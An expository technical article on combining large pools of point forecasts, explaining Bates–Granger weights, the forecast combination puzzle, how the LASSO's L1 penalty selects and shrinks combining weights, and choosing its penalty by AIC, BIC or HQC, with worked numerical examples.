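# Combining large pools of point forecasts with the LASSO, and choosing its penalty by AIC, BIC or HQC

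## Combining many forecasts by regression

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. A central bank may have inflation forecasts from several dozen banks and institutes, and a power trader may have run hundreds of versions of one model to predict tomorrow's electricity price. Either can take a weighted sum of all the forecasts instead of choosing one. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight, and they credit a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger with making it a field of research.

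Choosing the weights is the hard part of combining forecasts. Ordinary regression gives sensible weights when there are few forecasts and a long record of their accuracy, but not when there are hundreds of forecasts and a short record. In that case, forecasters may use the LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero.

Some terms first. The *forecast pool* is the set of N point forecasts of one target that the user has to hand, a point forecast being a single number rather than a range or a distribution. The *averaging window* is the stretch of T past periods for which the user knows both the forecasts and the outcomes. From the window the user works out a *combining weight* wᵢ for each forecast fᵢ, and then applies the weights to a new period:

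combined forecast = Σ wᵢfᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, N

The combination that sets every weight to 1/N is the *simple average*. It needs no window at all.

### Two forecasts

Bates and Granger combined two forecasts of the passenger miles that airlines flew in each month of 1953. One came from exponential smoothing (a running average that gives recent months more weight) and the other from a Box–Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the errors. In July the smoothing forecast was 24 too high and the Box–Jenkins forecast 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so averaging did not help. Over the whole year the mean squared error was 196 for smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for their simple average.

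The calculation behind this is short. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation ρ between their errors. Put weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The variance of the combined error is then

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

which is a parabola in w with its lowest point at

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

This is the Bates–Granger weight. Setting w to 0 or 1 gives back one of the original forecasts, so in theory, as Lee notes in *Combining Forecasts with Many Predictors*, the best combination can't do worse than the better of the two.

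The forecast errors in the airline example, which started the search for optimal weights, have a correlation of about 0.56. If we treat mean squared errors as variances, as Bates and Granger did, the best weight on the smoothing forecast is 0.475. This weight gives a mean squared error of 149.9, compared with 150.0 for the simple average.

Forecasters usually report accuracy in one of two measures, computed on a *test period* that played no part in estimating the weights. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the root. For outcomes yₜ and forecasts ŷₜ over H test periods:

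MAE = (1/H) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|

RMSE = √[(1/H) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²]

Both are in the units of the target. Squaring makes the RMSE more sensitive to a few large misses, so the two can rank forecasts differently. On the airline data they agree:

| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| Box–Jenkins | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Simple average | 10.3 | 12.2 |

### From weights to a regression

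With N forecasts the same minimisation needs the whole matrix of error variances and covariances. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, showed that a regression gets to the same place. The outcome is the dependent variable, the forecasts are the explanatory variables, and the coefficients are the combining weights. One line of algebra explains why. If the weights sum to one, then

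y − Σ wᵢfᵢ = Σ wᵢ(y − fᵢ)

so the residual of the regression is the weighted sum of the individual errors. Least squares picks the weights with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS) inside the window, and for unbiased forecasts those are the Bates–Granger weights computed from the same data.

Granger and Ramanathan compared three versions: weights that sum to one, unrestricted weights, and unrestricted weights plus a constant. They preferred the last because the constant can absorb any bias in the forecasts. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that the restrictions may be worth keeping for prediction, and found that they gave small gains on forecasts of US national product. Restrictions cannot improve the fit within the estimation window, but they leave fewer coefficients to estimate. Here they remove only one or two, but with hundreds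 of forecasts, the trade-off between fit and the number of coefficients becomes the main concern.

### Where large pools come from

Surveys and scientific collaborations can supply many forecasts at once. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, counted 256 forecasters who had contributed to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1980, though forecasters join and leave, and often skip quarters. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from modelling teams, and *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports 48 models over 52 weeks.

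A forecaster can also build a pool from a single model by estimating it on many different lengths of history and keeping every forecast. A short window adapts faster to recent changes than a long one but gives noisier estimates, and nobody knows beforehand which length will forecast best. Wang and colleagues describe a neural network, N-BEATS, whose designers trained it on six window lengths, and the same approach has produced a pool of 673 forecasts in electricity price forecasting. These estimation windows are separate from the averaging window, which is used to estimate the weights. Lee mentions a related method, bagging, which refits the model to many random resamples of the training data.

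Pools of this kind contain many nearly identical forecasts. For example, a model estimated on 400 days of data will almost always give nearly the same forecast as the same model estimated on 401 days.

### Why least squares breaks down

Trouble starts well before N reaches T. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, put a price on estimating the weights. Let V be the error variance under the true optimal weights, and G the amount by which the simple average exceeds it. Then the expected advantage of estimated weights over the simple average is roughly

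G − V × (N − 1)/T

The first term is the gain from using perfect weights, and the second is the loss from having to estimate them. For the airlines, G is 0.1 and V is about 150, so with one free weight and twelve months of data the loss is 12.5, more than a hundred times the possible gain. This calculation is rough because it treats the errors as independent from month to month, whereas Liu and Vasnev find that the simple average's errors were strongly autocorrelated. The loss rises linearly with the number of forecasts. With 21 forecasts and 40 quarters of data, it is half of V. Elliott and Liao describe their formula as the best case for least squares.

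The problem is worse when the forecasts are nearly identical. Lee shows that the Bates–Granger weight on the less accurate of two forecasts turns negative once the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With error variances of 144 and 100, that ratio is 0.83. The worse forecast gets a weight of −0.29 at a correlation of 0.90, −0.88 at 0.95 and −1.46 at 0.97, where the better forecast gets 2.46. A negative weight can be reasonable, because subtracting one forecast from the other cancels the error they share. Lee compares this to a trader who sells one of two similar stocks short and buys the other. But the right amount to subtract depends on the correlation, which is hard to estimate precisely. With 20 observations, the standard error of a correlation near 0.95 is about 0.02. High correlations are also typical. Among 1,229 pairs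 of forecasters in the US survey, Elliott found only one pair with negatively correlated errors, and the most common correlations were close to one.

Least squares has no unique solution when the number of forecasts, N, exceeds the number of past periods, T, as with three forecasts and only two past periods.

| | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Period 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
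| Period 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | unknown |

Each of the following sets of weights reproduces both known outcomes exactly:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | RSS | Forecast for period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Infinitely many others do as well: start from the first row and add any multiple of (1, −2, 1). All three forecasts for period 3 lie between 2 and 3, yet the combined forecast can be any number whatever, and the record offers no reason to prefer one over another. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't help here, since all of these already do. (With less regular numbers that requirement would leave exactly one perfect fit, and a fourth forecast would bring back the infinity of them.)

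This situation occurs in practice. In *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, Diebold and Shin (2018) had 23 forecasters of euro area growth but windows of at most 20 quarters, so they had to leave least squares out of their comparison.

### The simple average and why it is hard to beat

Any scheme for choosing weights has to beat the simple average, and most have trouble doing so. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, asked why the simple average did so well against more sophisticated methods. In theory, weights fitted to past data should do better than the simple average, but in practice they keep doing worse. James Stock and Mark Watson named this pattern the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

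Elliott and Liao compared estimated weights with equal ones for every group of three forecasters in the US survey who had predicted growth in the same quarters more than 40 times. There were 6,648 such groups. The estimated weights were always more accurate on the data used to estimate them, as they must be. On new data, the simple average was more accurate in about half of the groups, even though each group had only two free weights to estimate.

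Estimation error is the usual explanation. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported it with simulations, in which combinations also did better when the weights ignored correlations between forecast errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues then worked out the theory in *The forecast combination puzzle*. The Bates–Granger formula treats the weight w as fixed, but a weight estimated from data is random. In the simplest case, where w is independent of the forecasts, the variance of the combination increases by the variance of w times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. If w is correlated with that difference, the combination is biased even when both forecasts are unbiased. Because equal weights are fixed, they introduce neither the extra variance nor the bias.

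This solves the puzzle only if the optimal weights would also gain little over the simple average, and there are reasons to think this is often the case. Forecasters who remain in a survey tend to be about equally accurate. Their errors also share a large common part, caused by shocks that nobody predicted, which no set of weights summing to one can remove. Elliott proves that if the individual parts of the errors are not strongly related, the simple average and the optimal combination become equally accurate as the pool grows.

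Not everyone blames the weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that noise in the underlying models can easily swamp even large differences in weights, so two combinations of the same models need surprisingly different weights before the difference is meaningful. Wang and colleagues report a related result, that estimating the weights adds no variability in large samples. That may well be right, but a large-sample result is of little use to someone with 20 observations and 23 forecasts.

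The simple average is still risky when the pool contains bad forecasts. Elliott and Liao looked for the worst case for averaging when forecasters are equally accurate, their errors aren't negatively correlated and no optimal weight is negative. They found that the best combination in that case drops some of the forecasts and averages the rest. Averaging everything does worst relative to the best combination when part of the pool is redundant, which fairly describes a pool of 673 runs of similar models.

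### Choosing a subset

The most recent large test suggests that it is hard to tell in advance which forecasts to drop. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined…*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the European hub's forecasts for five countries on 52 weekly dates from March 2021 to March 2022. At each date they picked the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks, combined them with or without extra weight for the better ones, and compared the result with the plain median of all available models. Averaged over the countries, the selected combinations mostly scored about the same as the median. For deaths, selection reduced accuracy more often than it improved it. The one clear exception was cases in Poland, which they suggest may be due to chance.

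In a second experiment they formed combinations of every size from the available models. Accuracy improved most as the combinations grew from two models to four, and only slowly after that. Some small combinations beat the full set, but nothing in the selection results suggests that anyone could have identified them at the time.

This evidence applies only partly to large pools. The hub's teams submitted distributions as 23 quantiles, and the study scored those rather than point forecasts. Its pools were small and, as Becker and colleagues say, contained no near-identical or clearly poor models, the two problems selection is supposed to address. They also ranked each model on its own score, so two near-identical models with good scores would both be selected, although the second adds almost nothing.

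A regression measures what each forecast adds to the others. Swanson and Zeng (1997), in *Choosing Among Competing Econometric Forecasts*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2001, used this to select forecasts before anyone applied the LASSO to the problem. They ran a regression on every possible subset of the forecasts and kept the subset with the best value of an information criterion, a score that combines the fit with a penalty for each coefficient. They tried the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the Schwarz, or Bayesian, criterion (BIC). In their simulations, BIC did better than the simple average and better than dropping forecasts with insignificant t-statistics. It also did better in a real-time exercise on nine US economic series.

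They distrusted t-statistics because of the same near-copy problem. With only three forecasts in the regression, the t-statistics were not significant at the 10% level for eight of the nine series. A user who relied on significance tests could end up with no forecasts, or with no grounds for dropping any.

The drawback is that a large pool requires too many regressions. Three forecasts have 7 non-empty subsets, 20 have over a million, and 100 have about 10³⁰. Subsets with more forecasts than the window has periods also lead again to the problem of perfect fits. The LASSO avoids the search by selecting and weighting the forecasts in one penalised regression, so the information criterion is used only to choose the strength of the penalty.

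## How the L1 penalty selects a few forecasts

The LASSO, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", is least squares with one extra term. Robert Tibshirani introduced it under that name in 1996. The user fixes a number λ, the *penalty strength*, and looks for the combining weights that make this sum as small as possible:

RSS + λ × Σ |wᵢ|

The RSS is again the residual sum of squares inside the averaging window. Statisticians call the sum of absolute weights the L1 norm, hence "L1 penalty". At λ = 0 the problem is ordinary least squares, which has no unique solution when forecasts outnumber observations. When λ is very large, any non-zero weight would add more to the penalty than it could remove from the RSS, so every weight is zero. In between, some forecasts have non-zero weights. These are the *active* forecasts, and k is their number.

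Diebold and Shin also write the problem as minimising the RSS while keeping the sum of absolute weights at or below a budget c. Each λ corresponds to a budget, though which one depends on the data. In the earlier example with three forecasts and two known outcomes, the absolute weights add up to 1 in the first two perfect fits and to 4 in the last two. A budget of 1 therefore rules out the last two, which gave forecasts of 0.5 and 4.5.

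Swanson and Zeng penalized the number of active forecasts directly when they scored every subset. They had to search through subsets because a forecast adds 1 to that number as soon as its weight is nonzero, however small the weight is. The LASSO objective is convex, so if no small change to the weights improves it, no large change will either. A penalty of the form λ Σ |wᵢ|^q is convex only if q is at least 1 and produces exact zeros only if q is at most 1, so only the L1 penalty, with q = 1, does both.

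### Why some weights are exactly zero

The zeros are easiest to explain in an artificial case. Treat each forecast as a column of T numbers, and suppose that the columns have unit length (their squares sum to one) and are uncorrelated with each other. No real pool looks like this, but the assumption splits one problem with N weights into N separate problems. If b is the least-squares weight of a forecast, its LASSO weight w minimises

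(w − b)² + λ|w|

Take b positive. For w above zero the slope of this expression is 2(w − b) + λ, which is zero at w = b − λ/2. If b is smaller than λ/2, that point is negative, the expression rises all the way from zero, and the best weight is zero itself. Negative b works the same way in mirror image, so

w = sign(b) × max(|b| − λ/2, 0)

This rule, called *soft thresholding*, moves every weight toward zero by λ/2, stopping at zero. *Ridge regression* uses the penalty λ Σ wᵢ², and the same calculation gives w = b/(1 + λ), which is zero only if b is zero.

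| Least-squares weight | LASSO, λ = 0.4 | Ridge, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

The LASSO and ridge differ in how much they penalize the first small amount of weight. Raising the third forecast's weight from 0 to 0.01 reduces (w − b)² from 0.0100 to 0.0081, a drop of 0.0019. This raises the LASSO penalty by 0.004, which is more than the drop, but raises the ridge penalty by only 0.00004. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so any forecast that helps at all gets some weight.

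With two forecasts, the weights that satisfy |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ c form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. The curves of equal RSS are ellipses around the least-squares solution. The LASSO solution is the point where the growing ellipses first touch the diamond, which is often a corner, where one weight is zero. The ridge penalty gives a disc instead, which has no corners, so ridge rarely sets a weight to exactly zero.

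The penalty also shrinks the weights that it doesn't set to zero. In the table, the weight on the best forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the weight on the second falls by the same amount. A λ large enough to remove many weak forecasts therefore also substantially reduces the weights on the strong ones.

### Which forecasts stay out

Real forecasts are correlated, and then no formula gives the weights directly. There is still a simple test of whether a given set of weights is optimal. Let r be the column of residuals, that is, outcome minus combined forecast, and let gᵢ be the inner product of forecast i with it: multiply the two period by period and add up. With centred data and forecasts of equal variance, gᵢ is proportional to the correlation between the forecast and the residual. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, derives the conditions, which in the present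 notation are

- gᵢ = λ/2 for every forecast with a positive weight
- gᵢ = −λ/2 for every forecast with a negative weight
- |gᵢ| ≤ λ/2 for every forecast with zero weight

A small extra weight ε on forecast i lowers the RSS by about 2gᵢε and adds λε to the penalty, so a forecast with 2gᵢ below λ isn't worth including. (Tibshirani's own threshold is λ, because he halves the RSS. Some software also divides the RSS by the number of observations, so values of λ from different sources are often not comparable.)

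The conditions involve the residual, so an accurate forecast may stay out because the active ones already contain what it has to offer.

The earlier example, with B's forecast for period 2 changed from 2 to 1, shows how the set of active forecasts changes with λ.

| | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Period 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Period 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | unknown |

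With all weights at zero, the residual is the outcome itself. Its inner products with A, B and C are 7, 6.5 and 9, so all weights stay at zero while λ is at least 18. Below 18, C enters with weight (9 − λ/2)/10. As C's weight grows, the residual shrinks and all three inner products fall, C's fastest. At λ = 8 the residual is 1 in both periods, and the inner products of A and C both equal the threshold, λ/2 = 4. A then enters, and the weights of A and C rise together as λ falls further. B's inner product stays at three quarters of the threshold, so B never enters.

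| λ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | RSS | Forecast for period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| just above 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.0 |

As λ falls, the weights change linearly between the points where new forecasts enter. *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* (2004) explains that this happens because the RSS is quadratic in the weights and the penalty is piecewise linear. As λ approaches zero, the weights approach the least-squares solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. When forecasts outnumber observations, this solution usually fits the observations perfectly, so a very small λ gives smaller weights than least squares but overfits just as much.

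With its original value, B is exactly halfway between A and C, and at λ = 8 all three inner products equal 4. For every smaller λ there are infinitely many solutions. As λ approaches zero, they range from weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on A, B and C to weights of 0.25, 0 and 0.75. Tibshirani proves that all solutions at a given λ have the same fitted values and the same sum of absolute weights, and that no forecast has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. Their forecasts outside the estimation window can still differ. For period 3 they range from 2.0 to 2.5, which is far better than the unlimited range under least squares.

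Such ties have probability zero if the forecasts come from a continuous distribution, regardless of the number of forecasts. They can occur with discrete data, such as survey answers rounded to a tenth of a percentage point. In Tibshirani's example, with five observations and ten variables, one algorithm returned four active variables and another returned three.

### No more active forecasts than observations

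The example has two known outcomes and never more than two active forecasts. In general, the LASSO needs at most min(N, T) active forecasts.

The LASSO always has a solution with at most T active forecasts. Suppose a solution has more. Each forecast is a column of T numbers, so the active columns are linearly dependent, and one can change their weights in some fixed proportion without changing any fitted value. The RSS stays the same, and the sum of absolute weights changes at a constant rate until a weight reaches zero. That rate must be zero, because otherwise a move in one direction or the other would lower the penalty, and the original solution would not be optimal. The solution therefore stays optimal as one continues until a weight reaches zero, and one can repeat this until only T forecasts are active. If the solution is unique, it already has at most T. An unpenalized intercept uses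 up one dimension of the data and lowers the limit to T − 1.

The limit depends on the length of the record, not on how many forecasts are good. Diebold and Shin began their exercise with a window of five quarters, so the LASSO could use at most five of their 23 forecasters. If 15 forecasters had each had useful information that the others lacked, the simple average would have included all 15 and the LASSO at most five.

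### Computing the weights

Two methods are in common use. *Least-angle regression* (LARS) computes the weights for every λ at once. Bradley Efron, Trevor Hastie, Iain Johnstone and Robert Tibshirani described it in 2004 in a paper called *Least Angle Regression*. The computer starts with all weights at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Work out the straight line along which the active weights move as λ falls.
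2. Find the next λ at which an inactive forecast reaches the threshold, and the next λ at which an active weight returns to zero.
3. Go to whichever comes first, and add or drop that forecast.

Since active weights can return to zero, the number of active forecasts does not always rise as λ falls. These returns usually add few steps to the path. In one example the LASSO path took 12 steps, against 10 for the version of LARS that never drops a variable, and in a larger one 103 against 64. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) puts the computation for the whole path at about that of a single least-squares fit, although according to the 2004 discussion some data sets need much more. In the worst case, a construction by Mairal and Yu that Tibshirani cites, the path takes (3^N + 1)/2 steps, which is about 1.7 billion for 20 forecasts.

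For each λ, *coordinate descent* updates one weight at a time. To update the weight on forecast i, it subtracts the other forecasts' contributions from the outcome and takes the inner product of forecast i with the remainder. It then moves this inner product toward zero by λ/2, stopping at zero, and divides by the sum of squares of forecast i to get the new weight. This is soft thresholding again, with the other weights held fixed.

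In the three-forecast example, we can start from the solution at λ = 8, where C has weight 0.5, and lower λ to 4. Updating C, then A, then B gives C a weight of 0.70 and A a weight of 0.08. A second round gives 0.652 and 0.109, and a third gives 0.635 and 0.119. B stays at zero throughout. The exact solution is 0.625 for C and 0.125 for A. Strong correlation between forecasts slows the procedure because every change in one weight requires corrections in the others.

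Users of coordinate descent usually compute solutions on a grid of λ values, from largest to smallest, using each solution as the starting point for the next. *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (Uniejewski and Maciejowska, 2022) used a grid of 20 values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, to combine the pool of 673 electricity price forecasts. The next section covers how to choose one value from the grid.

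### Near-identical forecasts

Forecasts of the same quantity resemble each other far more than the variables in most regressions do. In the extreme case, suppose two forecasts are identical and their weights should sum to 0.4. Any non-negative split, such as 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.3, gives the same fit and the same penalty. A split with a negative part, such as 0.6 and −0.2, gives the same fit but a larger penalty. The choice among non-negative splits is arbitrary and can depend on incidental details such as the order of the columns. Ridge regression would divide the weight equally, because 0.2² + 0.2² is less than 0.4².

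When two forecasts are almost identical, the LASSO usually has a unique solution, but small changes in the data can change which forecast it selects. For example, suppose two unit-length columns have an inner product of 0.99 with each other, and inner products of 0.80 and 0.79 with the outcome. At λ = 0.4, the first gets a weight of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The second then has an inner product of 0.79 − 0.99 × 0.60 = 0.196 with the residual, just under the threshold of 0.2, so its weight is zero. If one new observation swaps the 0.80 and the 0.79, the second forecast gets the weight of 0.60 and the first gets zero.

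In a pool built from different estimation windows, neighbouring windows give almost the same forecast, so the LASSO will switch between them all the time. The list of active forecasts is then a poor guide to which forecasts are good. For example, a switch from the 700-day window today to the 701-day window tomorrow is not meaningful.

The combined forecast changes much less than the list of selected forecasts. In the example above, it changes by 0.60 times the difference between the two forecasts, which is small because they are near-copies. But two forecasts can agree throughout the averaging window and then diverge, perhaps because one of the underlying models reacts differently to a shock. The earlier, arbitrary choice between them then has a larger effect on the combined forecast.

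Near-copies also cause trouble for the simple average. The 673 estimation windows run from 56 to 728 days. More than half are longer than a year, and only 57 are 112 days or shorter, so the short windows have 8.5% of the total weight in a simple average. Uniejewski and Maciejowska object that the long windows therefore obscure recent local behaviour. The LASSO has an advantage here, because adding another hundred exact copies of a forecast neither improves the fit nor lowers the penalty, and so leaves the combined forecast unchanged. Users who want near-copies to share the weight can add a squared penalty, which gives the *elastic net*.

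### Shrinkage of the level

A good forecast used alone has a natural weight of one, so shrinking its weight toward zero pulls the combined forecast away from the level of the target. In most regressions, shrinking coefficients toward zero makes more sense, because a zero coefficient means that a variable has no effect.

Suppose the only active forecast is unbiased and the penalty has reduced its weight to 0.9. When that forecast is 50, the combined forecast without an intercept is 45. The three-forecast example has the same defect at λ = 8, where the combined forecast for period 3 is 1.0 although every forecast in the pool is 2 or 3.

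An unpenalised intercept corrects most of this error. If the outcome and the forecast both average 40 inside the window, the intercept is 40 − 0.9 × 40 = 4, and the combined forecast is 4 + 0.9 × 50 = 49. Equivalently, the combined forecast is 40 + 0.9 × (50 − 40), so it shrinks toward the window average instead of toward zero. This works well if the target fluctuates around a stable mean. If the level has shifted permanently from 40 to 50, the combined forecast will be too low by 1 until the window reflects the new level. If λ is so large that every forecast has zero weight, the prediction is the window average, 40.

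The missing weight also leaves a pattern in the errors. Without an intercept, the error of any combination is

y − Σ wᵢfᵢ = (1 − Σ wᵢ) × y + Σ wᵢ(y − fᵢ)

When the weights sum to 0.9, a tenth of the outcome becomes part of the combination's error. If the outcome is serially correlated, the combination's errors generally will be too, even if the individual forecasters make uncorrelated errors. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, credit this argument to a 1988 paper by Diebold.

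Diebold and Shin observe that the LASSO correctly sets some weights to zero but wrongly shrinks the rest toward zero as well. They propose shrinking them toward equality instead, which a later section covers.

### Scaling the forecasts

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the forecasts. For a single active forecast, the penalty lowers the weight by λ divided by twice the forecast's sum of squares. With 100 days of forecasts near 50, the sum of squares is about 250,000, so a λ of 50,000 lowers the weight by 0.1. Including an intercept has the effect of subtracting the mean first. If the forecast's standard deviation is 5, the sum of squares is then 2,500, and a λ of 500 lowers the weight by the same amount.

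Most users of the LASSO also divide each variable by its standard deviation, because otherwise the penalty on a variable would depend on whether it was measured in metres or kilometres. Diebold and Shin see no need to do this with forecasts, which are all in the same units as the target.

Forecasts of the same outcome share its units, but standardising them still affects the selection. Adding random noise to a forecast hardly changes its covariance with the outcome. Without standardisation, the original and the noisier version therefore have about the same inner product at the start of the path, and which enters first is a matter of chance. Dividing each by its standard deviation makes the noisier version's inner product smaller, so the original enters first. The harm from skipping this step is limited, because the noisier forecast's inner product falls faster once it has some weight, and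 the cleaner one soon enters too. But if the forecasts from short windows are more variable, standardisation tilts the selection toward long windows.

### Negative weights

The LASSO allows negative weights, but its penalty grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the earlier calculation with error variances of 144 and 100 and a correlation of 0.97, the optimal weights were −1.46 and 2.46. Their absolute values add up to 3.92, compared with 1 for non-negative weights that sum to one. The penalty therefore suppresses the offsetting weights that least squares gives to nearly identical forecasts. In the example with inner products of 0.80 and 0.79, the least-squares weights are 0.90 and −0.10, but the LASSO gives the second forecast a nonzero weight only when λ has fallen to about 0.002.

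This may lose the benefit of negative weights, which Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) demonstrate in *Too similar to combine?*. Suppose two forecasts, 46 and 48, tend to miss in the same direction, and the first tends to miss by more. It is then reasonable to conclude that the true value is above 48. A weight of −0.5 on the first and 1.5 on the second gives 49, which no combination with non-negative weights summing to one can reach. However, the optimal weights are least stable when the forecasts are highly correlated and about equally variable.

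The common practice is to set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this helps by reducing the variance of the weights, but that zero is an arbitrary cut-off. On the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, allowing slightly negative weights sometimes improved accuracy by more than 10% over a cut-off at zero. The best cut-off must be chosen from the data, so allowing negative weights replaces an arbitrary choice with a tuning problem. The LASSO penalizes negative weights in proportion to their size, at the same rate as positive ones, and has no such cut-off.

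### Weights that sum to one

Forcing the weights to sum to one is the obvious way to correct a combined forecast that is too low, but it changes how the L1 penalty works. Let M be the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. The positive weights must then add up to 1 + M, so the sum of absolute weights is 1 + 2M and the penalty is λ + 2λM. The first term doesn't depend on the weights, so only negative weights increase the penalty. Once λ is large enough to remove them all, raising it further has no effect on the weights.

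Also requiring that no weight be negative makes the whole penalty constant, so the user can drop it and solve a least-squares problem with two constraints. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone proposed this method for large pools in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (working paper 2012, journal version 2015). They showed that it is a special case of the LASSO, that it works when N exceeds T, and that it usually sets many weights to exactly zero. The method has no λ, so the user cannot adjust how many forecasts it selects.

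A forecast gets zero weight if the inner product of its errors with the combination's errors is larger than the combination's RSS, a condition much like the one for the ordinary LASSO. With two unbiased forecasts, the less accurate one therefore gets zero weight once its unconstrained weight would be negative, which happened at a correlation of 0.83 in the earlier example. Most survey forecasters have errors more highly correlated than that, so one would expect very few to get any weight.

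Conflitti and colleagues found that only a few of the 63 forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey received weight at any one time, using quarterly rounds from 1999 to 2010. The number ranged from one to six for GDP growth and from two to five for inflation, so at times a single forecaster received all the weight for GDP. The set changed from quarter to quarter, which they attribute to the collinearity of the forecasts. For inflation the mean squared error was 0.77, against 0.84 for equal weights, a statistically significant gain. For GDP it was 2.80, against 2.76 for equal weights, a difference that chance could easily explain. They call the gains modest and suggest that the forecasters may have been too similar. The results are still respectable for weights estimated from a window of only 20 quarters.

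Zou and colleagues compare the constraints theoretically. Tighter constraints tend to increase the bias of the combined forecast and lower its variance. Their upper bounds on the forecast error include the sum of squared weights, so the largest value this sum can take under a constraint indicates how large the error can get.

| Constraint on the weights | Unbiased if every forecast is unbiased | Exact zeros | Largest possible sum of squared weights |
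|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only with an intercept | No | Unlimited |
| Sum to one | Yes | No | Unlimited |
| Each between 0 and 1 | Not in general | Possible | N |
| Each between 0 and 1, sum to one | Yes | Possible | 1 |

The zeros come from the ban on negative weights. Requiring only that the weights sum to one leaves every forecast active unless something else, such as an L1 penalty, removes some. The method in the last row looks best for a large pool, but it assumes that the forecasts are unbiased. If every forecaster is too optimistic, any such combination will be too, whereas an intercept could correct the error.

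Their results on uniqueness and on zeros also assume that no forecast in the window is an exact linear combination of the others, which cannot hold when N exceeds T. The weights may then not be unique. In the original three-forecast example, the weights (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0, 0.75) both satisfy the two constraints and fit perfectly. This is less of a problem in practice, because a perfect fit requires the outcome to lie within the range of the forecasts in every period, and forecasters often all miss on the same side.

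For users who can't decide which constraint to use, Zou and colleagues propose computing prediction intervals under each and choosing the constraint that gives the shortest intervals. Their procedure splits the window at random into three equal parts, which leaves only six or seven observations in each part with 20 quarters of data.

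## How AIC, BIC and HQC choose the penalty strength

A grid of 20 λ values gives 20 different combined forecasts, and the user must choose one. Choosing the λ with the best fit inside the averaging window would always select the smallest one, because the RSS never rises as λ falls. An information criterion therefore adds a penalty for every active forecast, and the user keeps the λ with the lowest score.

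### The procedure

For each averaging window, the computer

1. sets up a grid of λ values
2. fits the LASSO at each of them
3. records the RSS and the number of active forecasts, k
4. calculates the score T ln(RSS/T) + c × k
5. keeps the λ with the lowest score and applies its weights to the forecasts for the next period.

The criteria differ only in the charge c:

- Akaike information criterion (AIC): c = 2
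- Hannan–Quinn criterion (HQC): c = 2 ln ln T
- Bayesian information criterion (BIC): c = ln T

If the criterion added nothing for each nonzero coefficient, it would always select the smallest λ on the grid. Some papers scale the score differently. *An Improved Online Penalty Parameter Selection Procedure* (Nicholson and Yan, 2020) divides it by T, while *Bridging Information Criteria and Parameter Shrinkage for Model Selection* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2013) halves it, so that AIC adds 1 per nonzero coefficient and BIC adds ½ ln T. Neither change affects which λ is selected. Counting an intercept adds the same amount to every score, so the user can leave it out of the count.

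A sensible largest value for the grid is the smallest λ that makes every weight zero. This is twice the largest inner product between a forecast and the outcome, which is 18 in the earlier three-forecast example. On a logarithmic scale, each value is a fixed fraction of the one before. For example, twenty values from 18 down to 0.018 fall by about 30% at each step.

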